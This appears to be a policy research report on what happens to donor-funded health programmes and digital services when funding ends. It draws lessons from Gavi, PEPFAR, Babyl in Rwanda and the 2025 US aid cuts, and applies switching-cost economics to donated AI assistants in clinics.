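Governments do not always look this far ahead when they ask for a vaccine. Gavi (2026) reviewed 30 applications from 2024 and found that 97% considered how much illness the disease caused, but only 40% considered the budget increase from the vaccine. Gavi had not required applicants to consider the increase, which is surprising given that its system is built around eventually handing over the cost.

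### Did children still get vaccinated?

Vaccination held up in most of the countries that researchers have followed. *Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance* (Kolesar, Spruk and Tsheten, 2023) compares each of eight countries that left Gavi's support between 2005 and 2017 with a "synthetic control". This is a weighted average of countries that still had support, with the weights chosen so that the average closely tracked the country before it left. The gap that opens after the exit is an estimate of what changed with it. The outcomes measured are measles vaccination, the share of children who had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3), and deaths between the ages of one month and five years.

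China and Guyana did better than their comparisons, and Albania, Bhutan and Georgia did about as well as expected. Turkmenistan's results were mixed. Its measles coverage did better than the comparison, but one statistical test showed a significant fall in DTP3 coverage, and its child deaths fell less than expected.

Bosnia and Herzegovina did much worse. Measles coverage there fell from 90% in the last year of Gavi's support to 68% by 2020, about 25 percentage points below the comparison. Ukraine's coverage collapsed and then partly recovered, but in 2020 it was still about 12 points below the comparison.

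Money alone does not explain either fall. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, other researchers point to distrust of vaccines, too few health workers and supply problems. Ukraine's decline began during a political crisis in 2007, a year before Gavi left, and false rumours about a teenager's death after a measles vaccination made it worse. Coverage in both countries was unstable or falling before the exit. Kolesar and colleagues argue that Gavi should treat such coverage as a warning and slow the handover. They also found that exits went better in countries with stable politics and effective administration, although eight countries are too few to test that properly.

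These countries are an imperfect guide to the ones now using donated AI. None of the eight is in Africa. China and Turkmenistan left in 2005, before Gavi asked any country to share the cost, so they never went through today's gradual handover. Angola is the only African country among the 19 that finished, and it is one of the two that came back.

Gavi's own tally is less encouraging. Of 17 former recipients it tracks, 10 had DTP3 coverage at or above its 2019 level in 2024 and seven were below it. Bolivia's coverage fell from 75% in 2022 to 68% in 2024. The tally has no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted vaccination everywhere. Countries that still had Gavi's support were also below their 2019 level in 2024, by an average of one percentage point.

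### Payments and prices

Governments nearly always pay during the handover. They contributed $301 million for 2025, 18% more than the year before, and every country met its obligation except six in humanitarian crises, which had waivers. But about a fifth of the money came from World Bank loans. Nigeria took out 93% of that borrowing, so it borrowed about $57 million in one year to pay for its share of vaccines. The loans are cheap, but Nigeria will be repaying them long after it has used the doses.

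The record also covers only countries that Gavi can still penalize for not paying. Gavi can withhold new vaccines from those countries, but it loses most of that leverage once they leave its support.

When the subsidy ends, countries also lose cash that helps to run the vaccination programme, technical and managerial help, and guaranteed access to Gavi's prices (Clinton Health Access Initiative, 2024). Some manufacturers have promised to keep charging former recipients roughly what Gavi pays, for a limited time and under certain conditions. *Costs of Immunization Programs for 10 Vaccines* notes that these promises are not legally binding and estimates what 17 self-financing countries would pay without them, using prices reported by countries that buy outside the main UN purchasing schemes. The indicators that Gavi reports to its board cover vaccination rates in former recipients but not the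 prices they pay.

### Vaccines that never arrived

A country can also finish the handover without ever having introduced an important vaccine. *Pneumococcal conjugate vaccine implementation in middle-income countries* reports that in early 2016, six countries that had left Gavi or were about to, including Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Ukraine, could still apply for the pneumococcal vaccine but had not done so. At the end of 2023, over half of the countries in Gavi's programme for middle-income countries still lacked at least one of three major vaccines: pneumococcal, rotavirus and HPV. The programme includes countries that Gavi had never supported before, so this figure is not a failure rate for the handover. But it fits Gavi's finding that children in lower-middle-income countries are protected against fewer diseases than children in the poorer countries Gavi supports.

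Governments probably held off on adding vaccines because their share of the cost was rising. A government that already struggles to pay for six vaccines has good reason not to add a seventh shortly before it must pay the full price for all of them. Gavi has since offered former recipients help introducing the missing vaccines, and countries in the programme had made 21 introductions by the end of 2025, against a target of eight to ten.

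### Extra time

Gavi has often slowed down handovers that looked likely to go badly. In 2023 it lengthened the final phase from five years to eight, and the 2024 board paper proposed 12 years for small island states. For 2026 Gavi raised the income threshold to $2,300, because some economies had stalled while their vaccine bills kept growing. Angola, Kenya, Laos and the Solomon Islands moved back to the preparatory phase as a result. So did Nigeria and Timor-Leste, whose national income per person had dropped sharply. The number of countries in the final phase fell from 11 to seven.

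The end date for Gavi's funding can move a long way, as it did in Kenya. In December 2025, The Star's *Gavi to send vaccines cash directly to Kenya* (2025) reported that the funding would end in 2029, after one earlier extension. A few weeks later, the new threshold put Kenya back in a phase that has no end date.

Even countries that had officially graduated kept receiving money. Honduras got its graduation grant in 2015, then another $3.3 million in 2016 and $1.5 million in 2018. This flexibility helps children and may be one reason the results look so good. It also means few countries have gone through the handover as the rules set it out.

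### Gavi's own finances

Gavi is short of money. It has cut its own staff and its support for WHO and UNICEF, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. The Center for Global Development calculated that Gavi's funding had already been falling since 2011, after adjusting for inflation, while the number of diseases it covers grew from four to 20.

Each country now gets a fixed five-year vaccine budget from Gavi, and cash support is lower almost everywhere. Gavi paused applications for new vaccines in May 2025, when it did not know how much money it would raise, and it expects countries to introduce new vaccines more slowly than in the past five years. In July 2026 its board kept the goal of vaccinating 500 million more children, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children*. But at the same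 meeting Gavi's staff proposed a lower target for reaching children who have had no vaccines.

The cuts affected countries that had left Gavi support years earlier. Gavi had kept helping some of them with polio vaccine, but decided to phase out that help. Bhutan and Vietnam asked for short extensions, and Cuba, in the middle of an economic and energy crisis, asked Gavi to reconsider. Gavi's staff did not ask the board to decide on the requests, because the board had already said it wanted no more exceptions.

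Governments will have to pay more in the meantime. Gavi expects them to contribute $4 billion between 2026 and 2030, nearly half the cost of the vaccination programmes it helped to introduce, according to allAfrica's *Lower-Income Countries Commit Record U.S.$ 250 Million Towards Immunisation*. That averages $800 million a year, more than two and a half times what they paid for 2025, though the $4 billion may include spending by countries that have already left.

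### Two American programmes in Uganda

Most donors have nothing like Gavi's schedule. *The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* (Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues, 2026) compares two American health programmes that ended in parts of Uganda. One, in the west, aimed to halve deaths in childbirth and ended in 2016 after five years. The other was the HIV programme of PEPFAR, the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which withdrew from ten districts in the north and east between 2015 and 2017 because they had relatively few cases. The researchers interviewed 98 officials, health workers and donor staff in 2022.

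In the west, district officials said they had kept and even extended the gains in maternal care, citing health ministry data that showed fewer deaths in all but one district. In the east, staff described a steady decline in HIV care. One clinic manager said, "When PEPFAR transitioned from us we were like orphans". Staff could no longer afford to visit patients who had stopped coming, and fewer patients had the virus under control.

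The same officials also cited a rise in HIV prevalence, from 0.64% in 2015 to 2.2%, but this is weaker evidence than the accounts of missed visits and lost staff. The survey behind the second figure dates from 2016 and 2017, while PEPFAR was still leaving, and prevalence also rises when treatment keeps people alive.

The biggest difference was in staffing. The maternal programme had hired midwives and nurses on government pay scales, and the districts put many of them on the public payroll when it ended. PEPFAR had paid for counsellors, data clerks and supply experts, whose jobs did not exist in the government's staffing rules, and some of its managers earned several times a civil servant's salary. When the money stopped, those people left. A ministry that inherits an AI tool could easily have the same trouble keeping engineers.

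Expectations mattered too. The American funders of the maternal programme repeatedly told everyone that it would last five years. HIV officials thought PEPFAR would probably return, so the government had less reason to step in. PEPFAR returned to the two districts in the study in October 2020. The maternal programme also had a political advantage, because local members of parliament quickly hear about deaths in childbirth.

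But Uganda had help taking over maternal care. The World Bank, Belgium, Save the Children and UNICEF all funded maternal care in the region afterwards, and the charity that had run the project kept importing spare parts for its equipment. The apparently successful handover to the government was therefore partly a handover to other donors. With aid now falling so fast, a health ministry cannot count on other donors stepping in again.

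### HIV clinics in the Western Cape

The government of South Africa's Western Cape took over 78 PEPFAR-funded posts after spending two years preparing for PEPFAR to stop paying for staff in the province's clinics. These posts were 40% of PEPFAR's clinical and administrative jobs in the province, but only 13% of all the jobs it had funded there. The Western Cape has some of the country's best health services, so with that much preparation it should have been one of the easiest places to hand over a programme.

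Chiliza, Laing and colleagues (2021), in *Program sustainability post PEPFAR direct service support in the Western Cape*, compared how many HIV patients stayed in treatment before this support ended and afterwards, in 2013 to 2015. They then chose 22 clinics to study more closely and interviewed managers and officials. Retention had fallen by more than 5% in 14 of the clinics, stayed about the same in seven and improved in one.

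The researchers chose the 22 clinics to show a range of situations, so 14 out of 22 does not estimate the failure rate for the whole province. The interviews are more useful for explaining why some clinics did worse than others. Large clinics could keep PEPFAR-trained staff on HIV work, while small ones had to move them to other duties. Chiliza and colleagues also describe managers who had treated the donor's staff as their own from the start, giving them clear roles and training them to see every kind of patient. One had a PEPFAR employee train a local replacement six months before leaving.

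A Nigerian evaluation they cite found larger losses after PEPFAR changed its funding. Access to laboratory services fell from 92% to 64%, and tracing of HIV patients fell from 100% to 44%.

An organisation can survive a donor's sudden exit if it has become independent. Jordan's national council for accrediting hospitals and clinics began with donor support and then became an independent body with a legal role. Jaouni, Lachman and Hassan (2026) report in *When donor funding ends* that the council lost staff training and other quality work when USAID abruptly stopped three of its projects in 2025, but kept operating. Two of the three authors work for the council, so this is an insider's account.

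### Do half of all programmes collapse within a year?

People who write about donor exits often repeat that 40% to 50% of programmes collapse within a year of losing their funding. Chiliza and colleagues put the figure at "at least 40–50%" of social programmes and cite two papers, but neither is the kind of study that can produce a failure rate for donor-funded health programmes in poor countries. Bracht and colleagues (1994) studied what a community kept going after a single health demonstration project, and Savaya, Spiro and Elran-Barak (2008) compared case studies of social programmes.

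A review of African programmes reports the opposite, but its details do not support that conclusion. In *Sustainability of Donor-Funded Health-Related Programs Beyond the Funding Lifecycle in Africa*, Ilesanmi and Afolabi (2022) searched 4,876 articles, kept nine, and concluded that seven of the nine projects (78%) had outlived their funding. Researchers assessed two of the seven in the same year the project ended. For three more, the review does not give the dates needed to tell how long after the funding the assessment took place.

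That leaves two projects with clear evidence from later years. One was a water and sanitation project in eastern Uganda. Pallisa district had 21 new boreholes when the project ended in 2001 and 320 by 2011, so drilling clearly continued. The other promoted family planning in Nigerian cities, where the effects were still visible two years later. Both were successes, but two cases can't show how often programmes survive.

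The review probably over-represents programmes that survived, because it included only studies that set out to examine sustainability, and researchers have less to study when a programme has disappeared. Better numbers would require follow-up evaluations, but only about 1% of development projects get one after the funding ends, according to a paper that Chiliza and colleagues cite.

The 40% to 50% figure might be right, but it isn't reliable enough to plan around. It also measures the wrong thing for a health ministry, because a count of collapsed programmes misses the losses at clinics that stay open. In Uganda and the Western Cape, clinics kept treating patients but lost follow-up, specialised staff and some of their patients.

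### What vaccines have that AI tools lack

Vaccines are among the easiest things for a donor to hand over, yet Gavi still needed long schedules and repeated extensions. AI tools would be harder to hand over in most respects, though not in cost. Running an AI assistant in 1,000 clinics would cost an estimated $2 million to $6.7 million a year, while Côte d'Ivoire may owe $35 million for vaccines in 2030.

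Gavi estimates that the vaccines it supported between 2000 and 2024 will prevent more than 20 million deaths. Even if that estimate is too high by half, it gives a health minister a strong argument for funding vaccines. A minister seeking money for Penda Health's assistant would have a trial that could not rule out that patients did no better with it.

Vaccine buyers also know the price. UNICEF and Gavi have agreed on $2.99 a dose for one malaria vaccine, according to World Pharmaceuticals' *UNICEF and Gavi to widen affordable malaria vaccine access*, so a ministry can estimate its cost from the number of children it expects to vaccinate. AI companies publish prices for their models too, but not for training and support, which cost more.

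Countries get low vaccine prices by buying together. UNICEF delivers nearly three billion doses a year, according to UNICEF USA, and a country that leaves Gavi can still buy through UNICEF. The closest equivalent in AI is the fee that the Clinton Health Access Initiative negotiated for tuberculosis X-ray software.

Most important vaccines have several manufacturers, so West African countries were able to replace Merck's rotavirus vaccine after the company withdrew. But in 2025 Gavi still judged the markets for rotavirus, malaria and cholera vaccines to be unhealthy, and its *Market Shaping Strategy* treats low prices and secure supply as goals that it has to balance. Several companies also make AI models, and a well-built tool can switch between models. The software around the model is harder to replace, because engineers have fitted it to one country's records and guidelines.

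Finally, the vaccine a government buys in the last year of the handover is the same one it bought with Gavi's help in the first year, or a close substitute. An AI model that a clinic tested at the start of an eight-year handover would almost certainly be gone before the government paid full price, and the ministry would take over the bill for something its own staff had never evaluated.

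## What happened to digital health services when the sponsor withdrew?

Donated AI tools resemble earlier digital health services, such as electronic patient records and phone consultations, more closely than they resemble vaccines. Sponsors have left those services in three ways. In a planned end, the donor and the government agree years ahead when the government will take over funding. In a sudden cut, the donor stops paying with little or no warning, but the software still exists and someone else could fund it. In a supplier failure, the company behind the service collapses, and the service may have no provider even if the government is willing to pay.

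### Babyl in Rwanda

The largest supplier failure in African digital health was that of Babylon Health, a London company that sold online medical consultations and software that assessed patients' symptoms. It opened a Rwandan service in 2016 with support from the Gates Foundation, according to *Harnessing AI for Healthcare in Rwanda*, an account by the business school INSEAD of an event with the company. The company shortened the name to Babyl because many Rwandans associated Babylon with a place of evil in the Bible, according to *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019), by the African health charity Amref.

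Babyl originally planned to rely on AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Rwanda partners with Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, telehealth company* described an app whose chatbot advised patients or booked them a remote appointment with a doctor. But only about 10% of Rwandans had smartphones, so Babyl let people call from any mobile phone and hired nurses to ask the questions that software asked in Britain. By June 2021 it was adding AI triage, which sorts patients by urgency, to its call centres and public health centres. Nurses and doctors still did most of the work by phone, so Babyl's closure is better evidence about suppliers than about AI.

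In March 2020 the Rwandan government signed a ten-year agreement to offer Babyl to everyone aged 12 or over. By August, 2 million people had enrolled and about half of them had used it, according to *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), an interview study by Rwandan and American researchers. The service reached 450 of the country's 510 primary care facilities. It was only partly a gift, because more than 80% of its clients belonged to the government-subsidised community insurance scheme and patients made co-payments. It is unclear how much the parent company and the Gates Foundation contributed.

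Babyl's care seems to have been good. *Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025) summarises a study in which trained actors posed as patients with malaria or a respiratory infection. Babyl's staff asked 60% to 100% more questions than clinic staff, in consultations that were 30% shorter, and ordered 70% fewer unnecessary laboratory tests. Clinic staff were more likely to give in when the actors asked for antibiotics they did not need, by 18 percentage points for malaria. The study covered only two common conditions, but they are among those a phone service most needs to handle well.

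### One month's warning

Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021, in a deal that valued it at $3.5 billion, and lost $221.4 million in 2022. Healthcare Dive (2023) reported that Centene, an American insurer whose plans had provided nearly half of Babylon's revenue, declined to renew its contracts in the summer of 2023, and that a rescue merger fell through days later. On 9 August two of Babylon's American subsidiaries filed for liquidation.

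Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, had met the head of Babyl, Shivon Byamukama, two days earlier to draw up a contingency plan. Byamukama was looking for investors who could keep the Rwandan service going, alone or with a partner, and said consultations were continuing without interruption (*UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, The EastAfrican, 2023). At the end of the month an American company, eMed, bought nearly all of Babylon's British assets, and care continued for the more than 700,000 patients in Britain.

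Nobody rescued the Rwandan service before it stopped around 7 September, the date a former employee gave allAfrica. That was one month after the minister's meeting and six and a half years before the agreement was due to end.

### What happened to patients, staff and records

The health ministry told patients to go to their nearest health facility. Vota writes that a fifth of the population lost access to digital care overnight, but that figure includes everyone who had registered. If, as in 2020, about half of the 2.4 million registered users had ever called, roughly 1.2 million people lost a service they had used.

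For those people, the loss was partly financial, because anyone who went back to the health centre had to pay costs they had been avoiding. Rural users in the interview study had saved 2,000 to 3,000 francs ($1.90 to $2.86) on each visit they avoided, several times what people in towns saved. Patients in the study with actors also paid about 20% less for a malaria consultation by phone than in person.

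Babyl employed more than 600 people, including doctors, nurses, call centre agents and software developers. A former employee said they had been out of work since the service stopped.

It is unclear who now holds the patient records. The 2020 agreement promised electronic medical records that would reduce duplication, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Rwanda's digital health revolution*. But staff at public health centres told the researchers that they could not see Babyl's notes even while the service was running. After it closed, nurses treating former Babyl patients still could not use what Babyl's doctors had learned about them.

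Rwanda has since invested in systems that it controls. Its health ministry planned to replace paper records by the end of 2025 with e-Ubuzima, a locally built system that lets health centres share patient data (TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout*). In April 2025 it also opened a national centre for analysing health data. Neither is a telephone consultation service, but Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues, writing in a Rwandan university magazine, present e-Ubuzima as the successor to Babyl and quote a patient who now calls his doctor in the morning and collects his medicine in the afternoon. Some remote care has therefore returned, though probably on a smaller scale. Rwanda, the first country chosen for Horizon 1000, now at least has its own system for storing patient records if another foreign supplier leaves.

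### Why did Babyl close?

Most accounts attribute the closure to the parent company. The review *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* cites Babylon's financial difficulties, and Vota writes that decisions made in London ended a service that worked.

For the interview study in Rwanda, researchers ran 20 focus groups and 32 individual interviews at 12 health centres, with 192 people in total. Health workers complained that patients arrived without any record of what Babyl's doctor had prescribed, and that the medicine was sometimes out of stock. Every participant over 50 had needed help from one of Babyl's agents to register, but five of the 12 centres had no agent. The service also excluded children and long-term illnesses such as diabetes, so some people tried it once and went back to their health centre. The researchers conclude that such problems, together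 with a reliance on donors, contributed to the closure.

That conclusion goes further than the study's evidence. The interviews took place between October 2022 and January 2023, at least seven months before the service stopped, so the interviewees could not have explained why it closed. The researchers did not examine costs either. Babyl had also grown to 2 million members despite its flaws. One of the institutions behind the study is the Rwanda Social Security Board, which runs an insurance scheme that covered some of Babyl's clients. That may help explain why the paper sometimes describes the closure as a halt for "system redesign".

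Bankruptcy explains the timing, but not why the British service found a buyer and the Rwandan one did not. Britain's much richer market could be the whole reason. But if the Rwandan service had covered its costs, it should have attracted a buyer, since it had a government contract until 2030. Transform Health's *Digital-First Integrated Care*, a case study of the Babyl model, had called for rules setting the fees that public insurers would pay for remote care. Mark Mugarura, who appears from his comment under Vota's article to have worked for Babyl, blamed the parent company's debts but added that telemedicine struggles to earn enough per patient.

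Most likely, the parent company's collapse stopped the service and weak finances in Rwanda kept anyone from saving it. Babyl's own accounts could confirm or rule out this explanation. India's e-Sanjeevani, a government-led consultation service that the researchers compare with Babyl, has delivered more than 10 million consultations, so remote care can last when a government runs it.

### When American money stopped

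The United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025 and had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes by March. Many African health record systems depended on that money or on American HIV funding through PEPFAR.

#### Malawi

Malawi's case is the best documented because the official responsible, Linley Chewere, who directs the health ministry's HIV department, described it. In *Lessons from Malawi on reprioritizing HIV Services amidst funding cuts* (2025), he reported that 90% of the country's 900,000 HIV patients attended facilities where PEPFAR's partners helped provide care. PEPFAR had also hired 4,451 of the staff. After the stop-work order, electronic records went down at many facilities, and some handed out HIV drugs without recording it. Laboratory information systems were also affected.

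When the ministry ranked its HIV services, it put support for the electronic records in the top group, alongside the drugs. Without records, a clinic cannot tell which patients have missed their medicine.

According to CQUIN (2025), a network of national HIV programmes, Malawi was still moving its HIV records to a national system in November 2025, ten months after the freeze, and was using scannable paper forms in the meantime. Running the national system and the paper forms together increased the workload and the risk of delays. EGPAF, the charity that helped maintain the old system, had described it as "sustainable", but the system was funded by PEPFAR through the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The disruption was therefore caused by the wider aid freeze, not just the closure of USAID.

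#### Zambia

In Zambia the software remained available, but some clinics could no longer connect to it. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 health workers at 34 facilities in April and May 2025. Several said the internet service that USAID paid for had recently stopped. One of them, a records clerk at a rural hospital, found it hard to work after a satellite connection went off. Another participant said their facility struggled to send its reports on time.

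These accounts come from a few of the 330 workers, about half of whom described no relevant changes. Staff losses were the most common complaint. Tantum and colleagues did not check whether the cuts had caused each problem, and they could not interview people who had already lost their jobs. Still, an AI assistant that runs over a donated internet connection would be just as exposed to such cuts.

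#### Kenya

In May 2025, Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, announced that the government would move important health data from servers in the United States to servers in Kenya. TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* lists the systems involved, which cover national health statistics, HIV patients' records, vaccination, blood donations and medical supplies. USAID had supported the development and maintenance of all of them. Health officials had reported losing access to data since March.

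It is uncertain how much of its digital health services Kenya lost, and for how long. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (4 April 2025) mentions only media reports that the national statistics were inaccessible. A government report quoted in Mwananchi's *US funding freeze derails Kenya tracking of disease outbreaks* warned of what would happen to the systems without money for maintenance. The charity Frontline AIDS later wrote that the electronic records platform had been disrupted. The loss of maintenance is well established, but the evidence for a long national blackout is thin.

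The Kenyan statistics system runs on DHIS2, free and open-source software that health ministries in 76 low- and middle-income countries use. No company could withdraw Kenya's licence, but the data was on American servers and American money paid for maintenance. A ministry that downloaded an open AI model and let a donor host it would depend on that donor in much the same way.

#### How general is the pattern?

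Karim (2026) argues in an opinion article, *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech*, that poorer countries never owned most of their digital health systems and had only "rented" them. He writes that when the funding stops, the platform stops. Karim co-founded a commercial health platform in Bangladesh, so he has an interest in promoting alternatives to donor projects. The three African cases support a milder version of his claim. Much of the software outlasted the funding, but clinics lost the internet connection, the staff or the upkeep.

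Governments also lost a way to measure the damage. USAID's closure ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview representative samples of households and have covered more than 90 countries. *When health data go dark* warns that without this support, countries will lack basic figures on their populations' health.

### Services that governments kept

Rwanda also provides an example of a planned handover that succeeded. TRACnet collects figures on HIV treatment by phone and over the web. PEPFAR began paying for it in 2004, and by 2015 the government owned it entirely. In *Telehealth After USAID*, Musuka, Jokwiro and colleagues credit handover clauses in the donor agreements, targets for training local staff, and a budget that moved to the government in steps. Their account is brief and gives no costs. TRACnet was also simpler to take over than Babyl, because it is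 a reporting system and employs no doctors.

#### Kilkari

Kilkari, a service in India, calls pregnant women and new mothers each week with recorded advice on their own health and the baby's. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, developed it in the state of Bihar, and the Gates Foundation, USAID and the Barr Foundation paid for the national version.

The charity first tried charging families. *Ten lessons learnt* (Chamberlain, Dutt and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost 169,000 families subscribed at about one cent a week. But phone companies kept 80% to 90% of such revenue, and the rest did not cover the cost of finding new subscribers in villages. The charity still had three and a half years of donor funding when it tried this, so it had time to turn to the government.

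The government agreed to take over after three years, as ITU's *mHealth Education at Scale* (2019) records, and the last donor funding ended on 31 March 2019. The service had to become cheaper first:

- Families got one call a week, because two would have doubled the cost of calls.
- Calls went out between 8 in the morning and 8:30 in the evening, instead of at the times women preferred, so that the equipment was never idle.
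- One simple form of Hindi replaced local dialects.
- Enrolment became automatic from the government's register of pregnancies, which removed almost all the marketing costs.

BBC Media Action also bought permanent software licences with no limit on the number of users, and made sure it could transfer them to the government for free. Chamberlain and colleagues argue that this can be cheaper than open-source software. Sometimes only the people who wrote an open-source program can maintain it, and Indian purchasing rules may require three valid bids before the government can hire them.

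Kilkari had reached 10 million subscribers by the handover and 24.6 million by 2022. The Indian charity ARMMAN now runs it for the ministry in 27 states and counts more than 58 million women and children reached, including everyone who has ever received the service. *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme* put the number of active users at 2.5 million when the total reach was 29 million. A low share is expected because the service ends when the child turns one.

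Mobile Kunji, another tool from the same charity, helped health workers advise families with a deck of printed cards and matching recordings that they could play on a phone. In Bihar, 144,000 workers used it, and it had a significant effect on a range of health outcomes. The national government decided against adopting it because that would have meant providing cards for a million workers, training each of them for at least a day, and paying large call costs. Officials also expected smartphone apps to make it obsolete.

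This is discouraging for AI assistants in clinics. Mobile Kunji is more like Penda Health's assistant than Kilkari is, because it supports a health worker and requires training and equipment. Kilkari plays recordings to patients, and a small central team can run it. A government choosing what to keep may reasonably prefer the tool that is easiest to run over the one that does the most good.

#### MomConnect

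South Africa's MomConnect sends free messages to pregnant women and new mothers by text or WhatsApp. Its help desk is staffed by people and uses AI to triage questions. More than 5.2 million mothers have used it since 2014.

The handover of MomConnect to the government is unfinished 12 years after its launch, even though the service is in an upper-middle-income country with a functioning treasury. ITU's *MomConnect* (2026), a prize entry about the project, describes the transfer to the health department as under way, with private donors still filling gaps and paying for technical upgrades. People nevertheless often cite MomConnect as a service that a government took over.

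Transferring the technology and the people who understand it may be what takes so long. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since upkeep is about $0.38 per user per year, or about $106,000 a year for the roughly 280,000 people who use the service each month. Even if that rate applied to everyone who had ever registered, the total would be about $2 million a year.

The same entry reports that 96% of MomConnect's users attend antenatal care, compared with 76% nationally. Women register for the service at their first antenatal visit, so a high figure is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of what the messages achieve.

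Political support has kept MomConnect going. The health minister at the time asked for it, and *Multiple pathways to scaling up and sustainability* found that two senior people, a deputy director-general and a technical adviser, stayed with it through changes of minister and swings in funding. Babyl also had a minister's support, but its survival depended on a company that ministers did not control.

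### How the three exits differ for a ministry

| | Planned end | Sudden cut | Supplier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | TRACnet, Kilkari | Malawi, Zambia and Kenya in 2025 | Babyl |
| Warning | Years | Almost none | About a month |
| What goes missing | The donor's money | Money for staff, internet, servers and repairs | The company and its staff, possibly its software |
| What the government needs to carry on | A budget and people who can run the service | Emergency money and control of the data | Another supplier, or the right and ability to run the software itself |

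The successes may not be typical. *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme* lists Kilkari and MomConnect among only four messaging services for mothers known to have passed a million subscribers. Nobody has a reliable survival rate for other such services, or for donor programmes in general.

Kilkari also benefited from lucky timing. USAID, one of its donors, had ended its support on schedule by early 2019. If the handover had been due in 2026, the same careful plan would have been disrupted by the aid freeze that also affected Malawi's records.

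An AI assistant can fail in another way, because the software around the model often comes from a second, much smaller company. If that company goes bankrupt, the clinic will have no way to use the model, even though the model is still on sale.

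## When does a free tool make a health system dependent?

A donated tool has made a clinic dependent if losing it leaves patients worse off than if the clinic had never had it. Suppose nurses make a diagnostic error in 30 of every 100 visits, and a donated AI assistant cuts that to 25. If the donor leaves and errors return to 30, patients have lost something useful, but the clinic had not become dependent. If errors instead rise to 35 because the nurses have stopped looking things up for themselves, the clinic had become dependent on the assistant.

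A health system can also become dependent without losing any skill. If replacing the tool would take a year of work, the ministry will pay extra to avoid that work, and the supplier can charge more than a competitor would. Economists have a well-developed theory of this pricing problem, but there is much less evidence on lost skills.

### Cheap first, expensive later

Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) explains that customers face a switching cost when they would have to repeat an investment, such as learning a new software package, to change sellers. A company that expects its customers to face switching costs has a reason to attract them with a low price and raise it later. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and gives the example of a printer that sells below cost but needs expensive ink.

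*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the research, gives the simplest model of switching costs. Two identical companies compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can promise its later price. Suppose serving the customer costs either company $100 per period, and switching would cost the customer $30. In the second period, the company that already has the customer can charge just under $130, because moving to the rival would cost the customer $100 plus $30. Both companies foresee that extra $30, so they compete for it by cutting their first price to $70. The customer pays $200 in total, the same as if switching were free.

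In this model, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge. A ministry that received three free years of a tool worth $200,000 a year could later overpay by $600,000 and still break even. This is a reason not to treat every introductory offer as a trap, but donated AI often doesn't meet the model's assumptions.

Companies rarely pay customers to take a product, so free is usually the lowest price they offer. If a one-year free trial is worth $200,000 but leaving would cost the health system $600,000, the supplier could recover three times what it gave away.

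The early discount also depends on companies competing for the customer. In a donated deployment, a foundation may choose the supplier before the ministry has compared suppliers. In that case, the foundation gets the low price and the ministry pays the higher one later. Farrell and Klemperer note that the early bargain is fair only if the same customers receive the discount and pay more later.

A supplier can also profit by providing poor service, so a ministry that has fixed the fee in a contract might still wait months for a repair.

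Klemperer concluded that in most models, switching costs raise companies' profits and make society as a whole worse off, but that there was little convincing evidence from real markets. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study of American federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy from the company they already used, even after the researcher allowed for other reasons to prefer it.

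### The highest fee a ministry would accept

The same reasoning gives a ceiling on what a supplier can charge after the free period:

Highest yearly fee = yearly cost of the alternative + extra yearly value of the tool + (switching cost ÷ years left)

"Years left" means how many more years the ministry expects to need a tool of this kind. Suppose an equally good alternative costs $200,000 a year, switching would cost $600,000, and the ministry expects to need the tool for five more years. Switching then adds $120,000 a year to the cost of the alternative, so leaving would save money only if the current tool's fee rose above $320,000 a year, which is 60% more than the market price.

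| Situation | Alternative, per year | Extra value, per year | Switching cost | Years left | Highest yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $200,000 | None | $600,000 | 5 | $320,000 |
| The ministry plans only two years ahead | $200,000 | None | $600,000 | 2 | $500,000 |
| The donated tool is better | $200,000 | $50,000 | $600,000 | 5 | $370,000 |
| The alternative halves in price | $100,000 | None | $600,000 | 5 | $220,000 |
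| Switching becomes cheaper | $200,000 | None | $100,000 | 5 | $220,000 |

Paying $50,000 more for a better tool is not a sign of dependence, because the ministry gets something for the money. Only the part of the fee that comes from the switching cost is an overcharge. Over the whole period, that part cannot exceed the switching cost, which is $600,000 in the starting example.

Governments with little cash are easier to overcharge. The ministry would have to pay the $600,000 switching cost immediately, but it would pay the higher fee year by year. If it had to borrow the $600,000 at 10% interest, the ceiling on the annual fee would rise from $320,000 to about $358,000.

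The formula also assumes that the tool is worth that price. If the ministry could easily go back to its old way of working, that is also an alternative, and a cheap one. This matters for an assistant like Penda Health's, whose benefit to patients is still unproven.

A supplier may charge less than the ceiling because it doesn't know how much switching would cost. A company that gave its product away for publicity would also look bad if it then overcharged a poor country. Companies that charge all their customers the same price have to keep it low enough to attract new ones, as Farrell and Klemperer explain. AI companies usually publish their prices, which gives a ministry some protection.

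Suppliers can overcharge more easily when they negotiate each price separately, or when they sell something the customer needs only because of its first purchase, such as repairs. The software around an AI model and the engineers who maintain it fit that description well. In the budget for 1,000 clinics, costs other than the model, including this software and engineering, made up at least 80% of the total.

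### What makes leaving expensive in a clinic

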